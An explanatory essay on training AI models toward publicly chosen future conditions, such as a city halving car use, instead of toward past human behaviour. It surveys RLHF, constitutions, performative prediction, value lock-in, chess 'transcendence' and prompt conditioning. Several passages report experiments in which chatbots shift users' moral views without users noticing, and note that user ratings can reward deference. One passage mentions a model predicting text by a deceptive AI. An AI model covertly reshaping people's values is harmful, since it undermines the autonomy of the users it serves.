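# Aligning learned systems to deliberately chosen futures rather than past human behavior

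## What does it mean to align a model to a chosen future?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Most of these systems learn from data instead of following rules that people write out. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the system's outputs fit the data, which records what people have written, chosen, done or approved in the past. Aligning a model to a chosen future means directing it toward a condition that people have decided to bring about but that the data does not show, such as a city with half its present car traffic.

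A target state is a described future condition that people have chosen to bring about, not just one they expect. Planners already use target states, for instance in backcasting, which starts from the target state and works backward to the steps that would lead to it. Machine learning has no counterpart in regular use. Together, the two fields have most of what is needed to train a model toward a publicly chosen target state, but no published project seems to have done so.

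### How a model gets its behavior

A training signal is anything that determines which outputs become more likely during training, such as example text, a label, a score or a reward. For a language model, the first signal is plain text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, training minimizes the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

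Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every training stage of such a model, so anyone can inspect the past it learned from. Their main mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from code. The web crawl ends on December 31, 2024. The team selected heavily from this record. They filtered and deduplicated 252.6 billion crawled documents down to 9.7 billion, kept only English, repeated pages that a quality classifier scored highly, and tilted the mix toward science and software. They used a further 100 billion tokens for midtraining, a late stage of text prediction on documents selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Developers therefore already steer the model at this stage by choosing which parts of the record to include and how often to repeat them.

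The next signal is demonstration. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on those answers with the same prediction loss. Training a model to reproduce the behavior in its data is called imitation learning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set the pattern for later developers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts.

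Ouyang and colleagues used those rankings to train a reward model, which scores the outputs of another model. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the difference r(A) − r(B) is the log odds that a person would prefer answer A to answer B. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents demonstrations, reward model and optimization as the standard sequence, and adds that developers in production keep repeating it with fresh data. The sequence relies on preferences that particular people stated on particular days. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to "the stated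 preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

Reinforcement learning does not have to use human comparisons. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, the check itself can supply the reward, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers often skip preference tuning for such tasks altogether. This is the least backward-looking of the signals, since a reward can depend on a measured outcome that nobody has ever achieved. The past comes back in through the model's own attempts. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and the best possible policy under that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

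p_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β),

where p_ref is the reference model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. If p_ref is zero, no reward can raise it. Even without the penalty, as *What Broke & Why* puts it, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

Written principles are the last common source. *Claude's Constitution*, a 2023 post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists principles that its staff adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, Apple's terms of service and other texts. The principles therefore draw on the past through norms that people had already written down. During training, the model used a principle to criticize and revise its own responses. Later, an AI judge used the principles to pick the less harmful of two responses, a job human contractors had done before.

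Papyshev (2025), in *Reversing the logic of generative AI alignment*, mistakenly describes such principles as hardcoded into the system's architecture, so that the model cannot violate them. Developers use the principles to generate training data, and a model can fail to learn them, as it can with anything else in its training data. Papyshev proposes instead to derive principles from the observed effects of AI systems, especially failures and harms. This would make the principles more responsive to evidence but also tie them more closely to what has already happened.

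The 2026 successor to the 2023 list comes closer to the idea of a chosen future. When Anthropic announced it, the company explained that Claude uses the new document to write synthetic training material, including conversations and rankings of possible responses, which can train later versions "to become the kind of entity the constitution describes". The document therefore helps create a model that does not yet exist. However, it describes a desirable model, which is different from a desirable city or economy because most of a city or economy lies outside the model.

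A model trained on the past still learns about more than past conduct, because people record what they did but also write constitutions, utopian novels, sermons, objections to planning decisions and designs for railways that nobody built. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because human text plays such a large part in its training. Human concepts include ideals. A base model can continue a manifesto as readily as an excuse, but learning to predict text does not alone give it a reason to act on one rather than the other.

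### Four things a model could be aligned to

The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible objects of alignment. Großmann (2026) takes up this list in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*. A different division is more useful for comparing alignment to the past with alignment to a chosen future. A model could be aligned to what people do, what they say they prefer, what somebody forecasts they will value, or a target state they have chosen.

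Alignment research seldom separates these. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and 91% did not name a specific group whose values they meant. They also classed 53% of the papers as treating values as static, but that figure is uncertain because their annotators agreed on this point only about half the time. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reports that papers also often conflate the behavior wanted from a system with the normative concept meant to justify it, such as a value, a moral judgment or an enforced norm.

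*Centaur* (2024) is the purest case of aligning a model to what people do. It fine-tuned a language model on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. The aim was to predict human behavior, including mistakes. Such models work well in situations similar to their training data and less reliably elsewhere. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) trained fourteen of them on the same choices. All fourteen beat the best base model in the study on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so on new experiments.

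What people do differs measurably from what they approve of. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 experimental participants. Base models predicted the responses better than versions further trained as assistants or reasoners. The differences were small (0.11 standard deviations on average for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models), but they appeared in almost every comparison, and within Alibaba's Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Further training can also have the opposite effect, as it did for the Centaur model, which moved 0.28 standard deviations toward human behavior on tasks outside its training set. The direction depends on the content of the training signal, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to align a model to a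 chosen future rather than past behavior.

Stated preferences can also change over time. Researchers usually survey moral preferences only once, as *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out, and this is reasonable only if people would give the same answers later. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested this by asking 404 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Every session included the same six cases. On average, people changed their answer to an identical case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved harder trade-offs. Some changes seemed to come from fatigue or inattention, and others from people settling on a simpler rule. The recorded choices alone do not show which changes a model ought to follow.

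Preferences also depend on how one asks. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, observe that people say they want accurate and honest AI, yet reward agreement when they rate actual answers. They propose deliberately departing from recorded behavior and training models toward the aspiration, defined as fixed minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. But they justify these standards by argument, no public has voted for them, and the standards cover how an AI system should act without describing a future society.

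Some proposals would align a model to a forecast of people's values rather than to their present opinions. The best-known is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarizes it as a superintelligent system working out what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had more time to deliberate, then acting on that. Nobody needs to have chosen the result, which is a prediction about hypothetical people and can be disputed like other predictions.

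A target state is something people adopt, unlike conduct, survey answers and forecasts, which a researcher can report correctly or incorrectly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) explains why more such data cannot replace that choice. A person who picks option A over option B may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misreading of the options, and a researcher cannot determine from more records of picks what the person ought to have picked. Assuming that everyone has a utility function and estimating it from behavior does not solve this problem, because the assumption raises the same difficulty.

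A council vote is also a record of the past by the time a model trains on it, so a target state can go stale just as a survey answer can. Großmann adds that AI systems may themselves shift the values by which people later judge them. The vote still differs from behavioral data in two ways. It refers to a condition that appears nowhere in that data, and its authority depends on how people made the decision rather than on how well it summarizes their habits.

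### A city that has chosen fewer cars

In a hypothetical city, people make 60% of trips by car, and the city has chosen to cut this share to 30% by 2040. The city also runs a travel assistant that suggests how to get to a destination a resident enters. The developers trained it on the city's trip logs.

The four possible objects of alignment immediately lead to different behavior. An assistant aligned to conduct would match the logs. Suppose it only predicts whether the next trip will be by car, and always assigns that a probability q. Its average loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6, the share in the logs, where it comes to 0.67. At q = 0.3, the share the city has chosen for 2040, the loss is 0.87, so an assistant that already behaved as if it were 2040 would be a worse model when judged against the logs.

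If the assistant were aligned to stated preferences, its behavior would depend on the question and the day. The same resident might ask for quieter streets in a survey and give a bus suggestion a low rating on a wet Monday. Aligning it to a forecast would require someone to estimate what residents will care about in 2040, perhaps after years of living with its recommendations. Of the four targets, only the chosen one contains the number 30. Unlike a text corpus, the trip logs don't record plans or dissent. They show that a woman drove to the hospital at six in the morning, but not whether she had argued for a night bus.

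The number describes the whole city in 2040, while the assistant answers one person at a time, starting now. It still does not determine which trips should change first, what the assistant should suggest to someone with a broken leg, or whether to suggest a bus route that does not run yet.

This raises two questions. The first is whether the assistant can be directed to the target when its training data show the opposite. This is partly a machine learning problem and partly a measurement problem, because somebody has to turn a condition in 2040 into a signal that can correct an answer today. The second is who may direct it. A public decision needs legitimacy, which gives the people bound by it reason to accept it even if they disagree, and some of the assistant's users will have voted against the target but still need to get to work.

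## Why might a model trained on the past hold society to it?

If nothing directs the city's travel assistant toward the 30% target, it might not help the city reach it. It might also make the target harder to reach, because residents act on its suggestions and its developers train the next version on what those residents did. Kenward and Sinclair, a psychologist and a philosopher, raised a general form of this worry before ChatGPT existed, in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (2021). They had in mind self-driving cars, software that informs prison sentences and programs that give moral advice.

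### Kenward and Sinclair's dilemma

The argument starts with the people who build such systems. Engineers have to give a machine some set of values, but the values that nearly everyone accepts, such as human rights, are too general to guide its decisions. No agreed account of human rights settles whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian. Engineers therefore turn to the values of their users. They also have a commercial reason to do this, because people tend to trust a system whose decisions match their expectations. As a result, the machines will mostly reflect prevailing norms.

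People then defer to those machines, because deferring saves effort and worry. Kenward and Sinclair compare this with non-religious Jews who ask a rabbi to decide a medical dilemma for them. Deferring can also ease a bad conscience, because people profess more demanding values than they act on, and advice based on ordinary conduct gives them an excuse for the difference. Kenward and Sinclair think environmental choices are especially prone to this, because a token effort often satisfies people. In the hypothetical city, an assistant that labels one driving route "greener" than another could have that effect. In *The Problem of Sustainable AI*, Schütze (2024) makes a related argument, based on critical theory rather than data, that "sustainable AI" reproduces the status quo.

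Finally, Kenward and Sinclair expect machine morality to become hard to change, as English employment law did. The legal scholar Deakin found what he called "frozen accidents" in that law. Rules that once suited masters and servants still apply to modern employers and employees, partly because later law built on them and partly because people find justifications for whatever arrangement they already have. Kenward and Sinclair add that moral progress has usually come from minorities who won over a majority through argument, example and self-sacrifice, and that these reformers cannot influence a decision that everyone has handed to a machine. Their argument requires only that people sometimes listen to a machine when they would otherwise have listened to a reformer.

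Kenward and Sinclair need some idea of progress to call this a loss, but a complete one would give engineers the values that are supposed to be missing. Their Minimal Principle of Moral Progress avoids this problem by setting only a sufficient condition. A change in values counts as progress if it alters behavior so that catastrophic, large-scale suffering becomes substantially less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. Other changes may be progress too, and many different sets of values could meet the condition. A target state need not meet it, since a city may want fewer cars just to have quieter streets. The worry about hardening still applies to such a city, because it depends only on a gap between what people do and what they have decided to do.

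Kenward and Sinclair think that building in more progressive values, the obvious remedy, also fails, which makes their argument a dilemma. One problem is legitimacy. An engineer who picks among possible improvements imposes the outlook of a small group, without the sort of democratic backing that an engineer who copies prevailing norms can claim. Kenward and Sinclair do not consider values that a public has chosen for itself.

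People may also reject the machine. Psychologists have found that people often belittle those who seem morally superior ("do-gooder derogation") and discount the opinions of people with a different social identity. An argument from a distrusted group sometimes strengthens the opposite view. Kenward and Sinclair expect a machine with progressive values to provoke both reactions, and it cannot win people over by making sacrifices.

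The support for these premises varies. Kenward and Sinclair cite a small number of direct studies for the claim that people prefer moral machines that agree with them. There is firm evidence that people rely too much on automation, such as accidents involving autopilots, but most of it comes from tasks that are not moral. The claim that norms would harden rests on an analogy with law, and the claim that people would reject progressive machines rests on an analogy with how people treat other people. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that they know of no research testing such rejection with machines, and that too few machines made moral decisions in 2021 to show how large the risk was. The premises are also in tension, since they require people to defer to conventional machines but resist progressive ones. Both could be true, and later experiments have made it possible to check.

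### How a forecast produces its own evidence

Machine learning has a mathematical account of the hardening step, so the step does not have to rest on a comparison with law. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

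Standard theory assumes that training data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of data that results once a model with parameters θ is in use. Developers who keep retraining on fresh data then follow this rule:

θ_next = the θ with the lowest expected loss on D(θ_current).

A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data returns the same model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lists recommender systems and traffic prediction among the settings where such retraining naturally occurs.

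The simplest example in *Performative Prediction* is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and it fits the city with small changes. Let q be the share of trips for which the assistant suggests a car, and suppose the developers set q to the car share in the latest logs. Suppose also that an assistant suggesting cars half the time would leave the city at 60%, and that every extra 10 percentage points of car suggestions adds 3 points of car trips. (These numbers are invented.) The car share s is then

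s = 0.6 + 0.3 × (q − 0.5).

The first assistant learns from logs in which 60% of trips are by car, so q is 0.6 and the share rises to 63%. When the developers retrain on the new logs, q becomes 0.63 and the share rises to 63.9%. Each later round adds less, and the process settles at the performatively stable point, about 64.3%, where the assistant suggests cars exactly as often as people take them.

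An evaluator who compared the stable assistant with the logs would find nothing wrong with it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable when the data it induces cannot refute its optimality.

Taking the assistant's influence into account does not help as long as accuracy remains the goal. Perdomo and colleagues also define a performative optimum, the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces. With squared error as the loss, this city's optimum is q = 0.75, which pushes the car share up to 67.5%. That assistant overstates car use, but a city where more people do the same thing is easier to predict, and the gain in predictability outweighs the error. The loss contains no reference to 30%. Even an assistant that never suggested a car would bring the share down only to 45%, so the city would also need bus lanes, parking rules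 or some other measure that changes people's habits directly.

The effect depends on how people respond to the assistant. Suppose instead that three in ten travelers copy the assistant and the rest follow habit. An assistant trained on the old logs would then leave the share at 60%. If new bus lanes cut the habitual share to 40%, the old assistant would at first keep the city's share at 46%. One round of retraining would lower it to 41.8%, and further rounds would bring it closer to 40%, so the assistant would delay the change but not prevent it.

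Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss has a suitable shape and the data respond weakly enough to the model. They also give a case in which the forecast flips between 0 and 1 forever, as might happen on a road that fills up whenever an app reports it empty. The theory shows when a model can perpetuate the pattern it learned, but whether real assistants do so is an empirical question.

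### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loop between chatbots and their users. They propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users who mistake the model for an independent source, and then learn the strengthened beliefs in the next round of training. The result would be lock-in, where some ideas or values become so dominant that the alternatives nearly disappear.

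In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person has private evidence and also hears the AI's summary of everyone's opinions. That summary already includes the person's own opinion, so the person counts it twice, and the AI then learns from the result. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group has zero probability of settling on the true value. With 100 people, this happens even when both weights are just above 0.1. However, the result applies to questions that have a true answer. A city has no true car share to discover, so only the loss of variety carries over to values, not the convergence on a falsehood.

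Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people, each played by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Another copy of the model acted as an authority that summarized the group's views on four disputed topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, because the instructions told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and they received no new outside evidence.

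Their real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a third-party site over about a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the rest. They arranged the concepts in a tree, from general to specific, and selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie in the tree. It is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

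They tested whether the diversity of users' messages fell over time, and whether the trend turned downward when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Diversity in value-related concepts fell among conversations with GPT-4 but rose among those with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. The trend turned downward at all three version changes for which they had data (p < 0.05 each). Among the most active 1% of users, after controlling for the user, date, language and other factors, version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures. Only two of these results were significant, and the one for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

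Even the clearer result has other possible explanations. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the age of its training data, and people may bring different tasks to it. Qiu and colleagues also have to assume that these conversations resemble ChatGPT use in general, because OpenAI may never have trained on them. Their method measures values only indirectly, because the concepts in a message show what a person asked about, and someone can ask about euthanasia for an essay without having a settled view of it. They describe their evidence as preliminary and say they are not yet certain why the drops occur.

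### Do assistants change what users value?

The evidence is much better for one part of the loop, a model's influence on the people who use it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favored one side, which shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterward.

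Later experiments extended this from opinions to moral outlook. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, set up GPT-4o to reason either from moral rules or from overall consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each group moved toward its model's principles. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination toward rules and 0.98 in their inclination toward consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Because the dilemmas were repeated, people may partly have remembered the arguments, but a second experiment found that the shifts carried over to opinions on public policy.

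*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against Kenward and Sinclair's prediction of rejection. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then talked to a chatbot, which argued for a stricter judgment if the rating was low and a more lenient one if it was high. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell less, from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings did not change after neutral conversations. Because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, some of the movement could have been extreme first answers drifting back by chance, although the researchers report checks that rule this out. Participants liked the persuasive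 chatbot as much as the neutral one and found it no less convincing, so being asked for higher standards did not put them off.

They also did not seem to notice that it was trying to persuade them. This matters for a target state because a city could hardly keep its own public decision secret. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people relied less on an AI when they saw a description of its values. So some of the resistance that Kenward and Sinclair predicted may appear once the values are disclosed.

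The effects look smaller with assistants that nobody has set up to persuade, which are the kind most people use. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults give advice on real dilemmas over three rounds. In the second round, participants either discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or read a fixed AI-written text about it. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything. Those who had a conversation then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had disappeared by the next task, which they did without AI, and people's rankings of their values did not become more alike. The conversations took longer than the reading, so the extra time may explain some of the effect. Still, even a temporary shift toward personal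 interests could work against a city that wants people to give up some convenience for their neighbors, since a commuter might consult an assistant every day.

Narrowing shows up more clearly in what people write than in what they value. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions and then to edit an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. They edited it 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Readers judged the AI-assisted paragraphs more alike on 22 of 29 attributes, but more politically extreme. *Reactive Writers* (2026) likewise found that people covered a narrower range of topics when they wrote with an opinionated assistant. Such text ends up online, where developers collect training data,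 so it could contribute to the feedback loop even if nobody's values had changed. Nobody has yet traced such text into a later model and on to that model's users.

Kenward and Sinclair's argument also depends on machines taking the place of human voices. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. The best evidence that people defer to AI on moral judgment comes from real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking among other things for users who handed their value judgments or value-laden decisions to the assistant. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became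 more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Users gave those cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer who trains on such ratings would unintentionally reward deference.

### Reformers are in the training data too

The written record includes people's objections to how their societies behaved, as well as accounts of that behavior. A model trained on the writings of abolitionists, suffragists and campaigners against urban motorways can therefore generate arguments for fewer cars for anyone who asks. On this view, training a model on the past gives reformers a larger audience than they ever had.

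Several findings support this reply. Lyu and colleagues got the same underlying model to argue persuasively for two rival moral theories, so its training on the past did not commit it to either. Kenward and Sinclair thought machines could offer little except reasons, which they considered one of the weakest means of persuasion, but reasons from a machine worked well in these experiments. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated moral advice from language models at least as highly as advice from professional ethicists. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rising diversity among GPT-3.5 users may come from people learning to use a versatile tool better. Kenward and Sinclair themselves grant that progressive machines might sometimes help.

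Models may not match prevailing norms in the first place. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models answered a questionnaire about moral values differently from a nationally representative sample of people, and that more capable models differed more. However, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models and models with extended reasoning came closer to human judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare. The two tests measure different things, so both results can be right. But a model can differ from its society without being ahead of it. The studies that Rahman and colleagues review mostly find that commercial models express the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations. For users elsewhere, such a model might spread another society's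 present norms instead of preserving their own.

This reply is weak because it relies on somebody asking for alternatives. *Tracing Moral Foundations* also cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the user, so a person with conventional views may get conventional reasons. Röttger and colleagues saw that people mostly accept the first text they are given. An interface could offer alternatives without being asked. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tested a tool that shows users the consensus answer and helps them depart from it. Ten of the 16 participants said the study changed how they thought about AI-generated text. Three were skeptical of automated divergence, and one of them wondered whether relying on AI to avoid the consensus would also lead to saturation.

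A resident who types a destination into the travel assistant is asking for a way to get there, not an opinion on cars, so the default suggestion is what matters. The reformers in the training data have no effect on that default unless the developers or the city change how the assistant ranks the options. Changing the ranking brings back the objection about legitimacy, which becomes more serious as models get better at influencing people. Kenward and Sinclair raised it against engineers who choose values on everyone's behalf. A default that carries out a public vote avoids that objection, though residents who lost the vote may have other complaints.

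## Can a model do what nobody in its training data did?

To change the travel assistant's default, developers have to make its model favor options that most people in the training data passed over. Imitation alone will not do this, because it reproduces the mix of behavior in the data. Developers can get the model to go beyond the people it learned from by changing how they sample its answers, what they ask for, or what they reward.

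### What imitation alone gives

Suppose k people produce the training data, and person i gives answer y in situation x with probability f_i(y | x). If everyone contributes equally, the data follow the average

f̄(y | x) = [f_1(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)] / k.

The prediction loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these averages, so a model with unlimited data and capacity would learn f̄ exactly. In the hypothetical city, some residents always drive and some never do, and the assistant suggests a car 60% of the time. Perhaps no resident drives 60% of the time, so even a perfect imitator can differ from everyone it imitates.

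It cannot do better than the best of them, however. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for the case where everyone faces the same situations equally often. They score each answer with a reward. The expected reward of a mixture is the average of its members' expected rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. They use the word transcendence for cases where a trained model f̂ does exceed it:

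R(f̂) > max R(f_i) over all i,

where R is the average reward over a set of test situations. The comparison is with the best single person, not with the whole group working together.

Changing how answers are drawn from a model can take it past this limit. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, a 60–40 split stays the same. At 0.1 it becomes roughly 98–2, and near zero the model always gives its most likely answer. Since the model has averaged many people, that answer is the one that would win a vote among them.

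Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small models (50 million parameters) on games from ten months of records from the website Lichess, which contain about a billion games. Each model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were given only lists of moves, without the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions where weak players might blunder, but in different ways. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating, which Zhang and colleagues connect to a lack of diversity in its data.

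### Errors cancel out, habits do not

Voting is only one route to transcendence. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To study them separately, they had simulated experts write about an invented world, then fine-tuned language models on the result. The models could not have seen any facts about this world's people and places before the fine-tuning.

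The chess experiment was an example of skill denoising. In the invented world, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly. Four in five experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, so the right answer was still the most common.

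Skill selection works even when people share misconceptions, as long as they mostly write about what they know. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert command of only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular fields. With enough experts who kept to their fields, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. For two experts a and b, the model can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0,

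where r is how well each expert does on question x and g is the share of the text about x that the expert wrote. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it.

Skill generalization covers questions that no single expert can answer. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts known to different experts, like "Where was the director of this film born?" The model answered 34% of them correctly after training on 80,000 two-step questions that single experts could answer. A simple guessing strategy got 20%. The model got more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. But writing out the step splits the question into two that somebody in the data could answer, so Abreu and colleagues count this as another case of selection.

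Denoising depends on errors being independent. If 101 people each have an independent 0.6 probability of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more people makes it worse. In the city, 60% of trips are by car, so a model that always gives its most likely answer recommends the car every time. Under the invented response rule from the previous section, that model would raise the car share to 75%.

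The chess players were all trying to win but made different mistakes, so removing those mistakes left better chess. Residents who drive are trying to get to work, not to bring the city's car share down to 30%. They drive for shared reasons, such as where the city put its roads and parking, so averaging their trips makes the shared habit clearer.

Selection and generalization could be more useful to the city. Some residents may already take two children to school by cargo bike, and a model that has read their accounts can explain how. It might also combine a bus timetable from one neighborhood with a bike-hire scheme in another to suggest a journey nobody has made. But as with the reformers' writings, the model will mostly use this knowledge only when a request calls for it, so the request would have to include the target. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery",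 where the ability is not a combination of things people in the data already knew.

### Describing the future to a model

A prompt can supply the missing target, because a language model predicts what follows from whatever text it receives. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how far this could go. It treats the model as a predictor of what its developers' data collection would show, much as another model might predict what a camera will see. A user can then ask for the text that would exist if some condition held. The paper's main example is AI alignment research written years from now. Similarly, the city could ask for the travel advice its transport office gives in 2040, when 30% of trips are by car. To answer well, the model would have to infer a plausible path from today to those conditions.

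It might instead produce text that someone today would write about 2040. Hubinger and colleagues thought language models of the time mostly did this. When they asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it did not treat snow in New York in July as a reason to reject an article. They drew only a weak conclusion from this, and the model is now old. But the difficulty does not depend on the model's skill. No training document comes from after the data was collected, so the most likely author of a page dated 2040 is someone imagining 2040.

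A prompt is also limited to specifying what a document or camera would show, not what is true. A report that car traffic has halved fits a city that built tramlines, but it also fits one that changed how it counts cars. The model's prediction will tend to reflect the most probable cause. To use invented figures, suppose its training data imply that a fuel shortage halves traffic in one city in a hundred, while deliberate policy does so in one in a thousand. Given a report of halved traffic, a shortage is ten times as likely as the policy, and the model's advice for 2040 will be about coping with a shortage. Hubinger and colleagues expect the explanations to get stranger as the condition gets less likely. For instance, a prompt for a complete solution to AI alignment dated today might lead a model to predict a text written by a deceptive AI.

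Hubinger and colleagues suggest several remedies, which they did not test. Developers could train a model on documents in chronological order, so that it always learns to predict later text from earlier text, although mostly over short intervals. They could mark every document with its date and web address, then ask for a page from a trusted site in 2040. Or they could remove the documents that make the desired condition look implausible. Adding the details of a city's plan to the prompt would rule out the fuel shortage, but it would also describe a situation even further from anything in the data.

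### Imitating whoever reached the goal

Instead of describing a goal in words, developers can label recorded behavior with the outcome it led to. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, developed a simple version for simulated robots. It rests on the observation that any path, however clumsy, is a successful demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended. From a recording, their method takes the robot's state s_t at some moment, its action a_t, and the state s_(t+h) that it reached h steps later. The training example is then "to get from s_t to s_(t+h) in h steps, do a_t", and training maximizes

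log π(a_t | s_t, goal = s_(t+h), h),

where π is the model's probability for the action. The robot then attempts new goals, and the method relabels those attempts and adds them to the data. In this way simulated robots learned to push objects and open doors without any human demonstrations.

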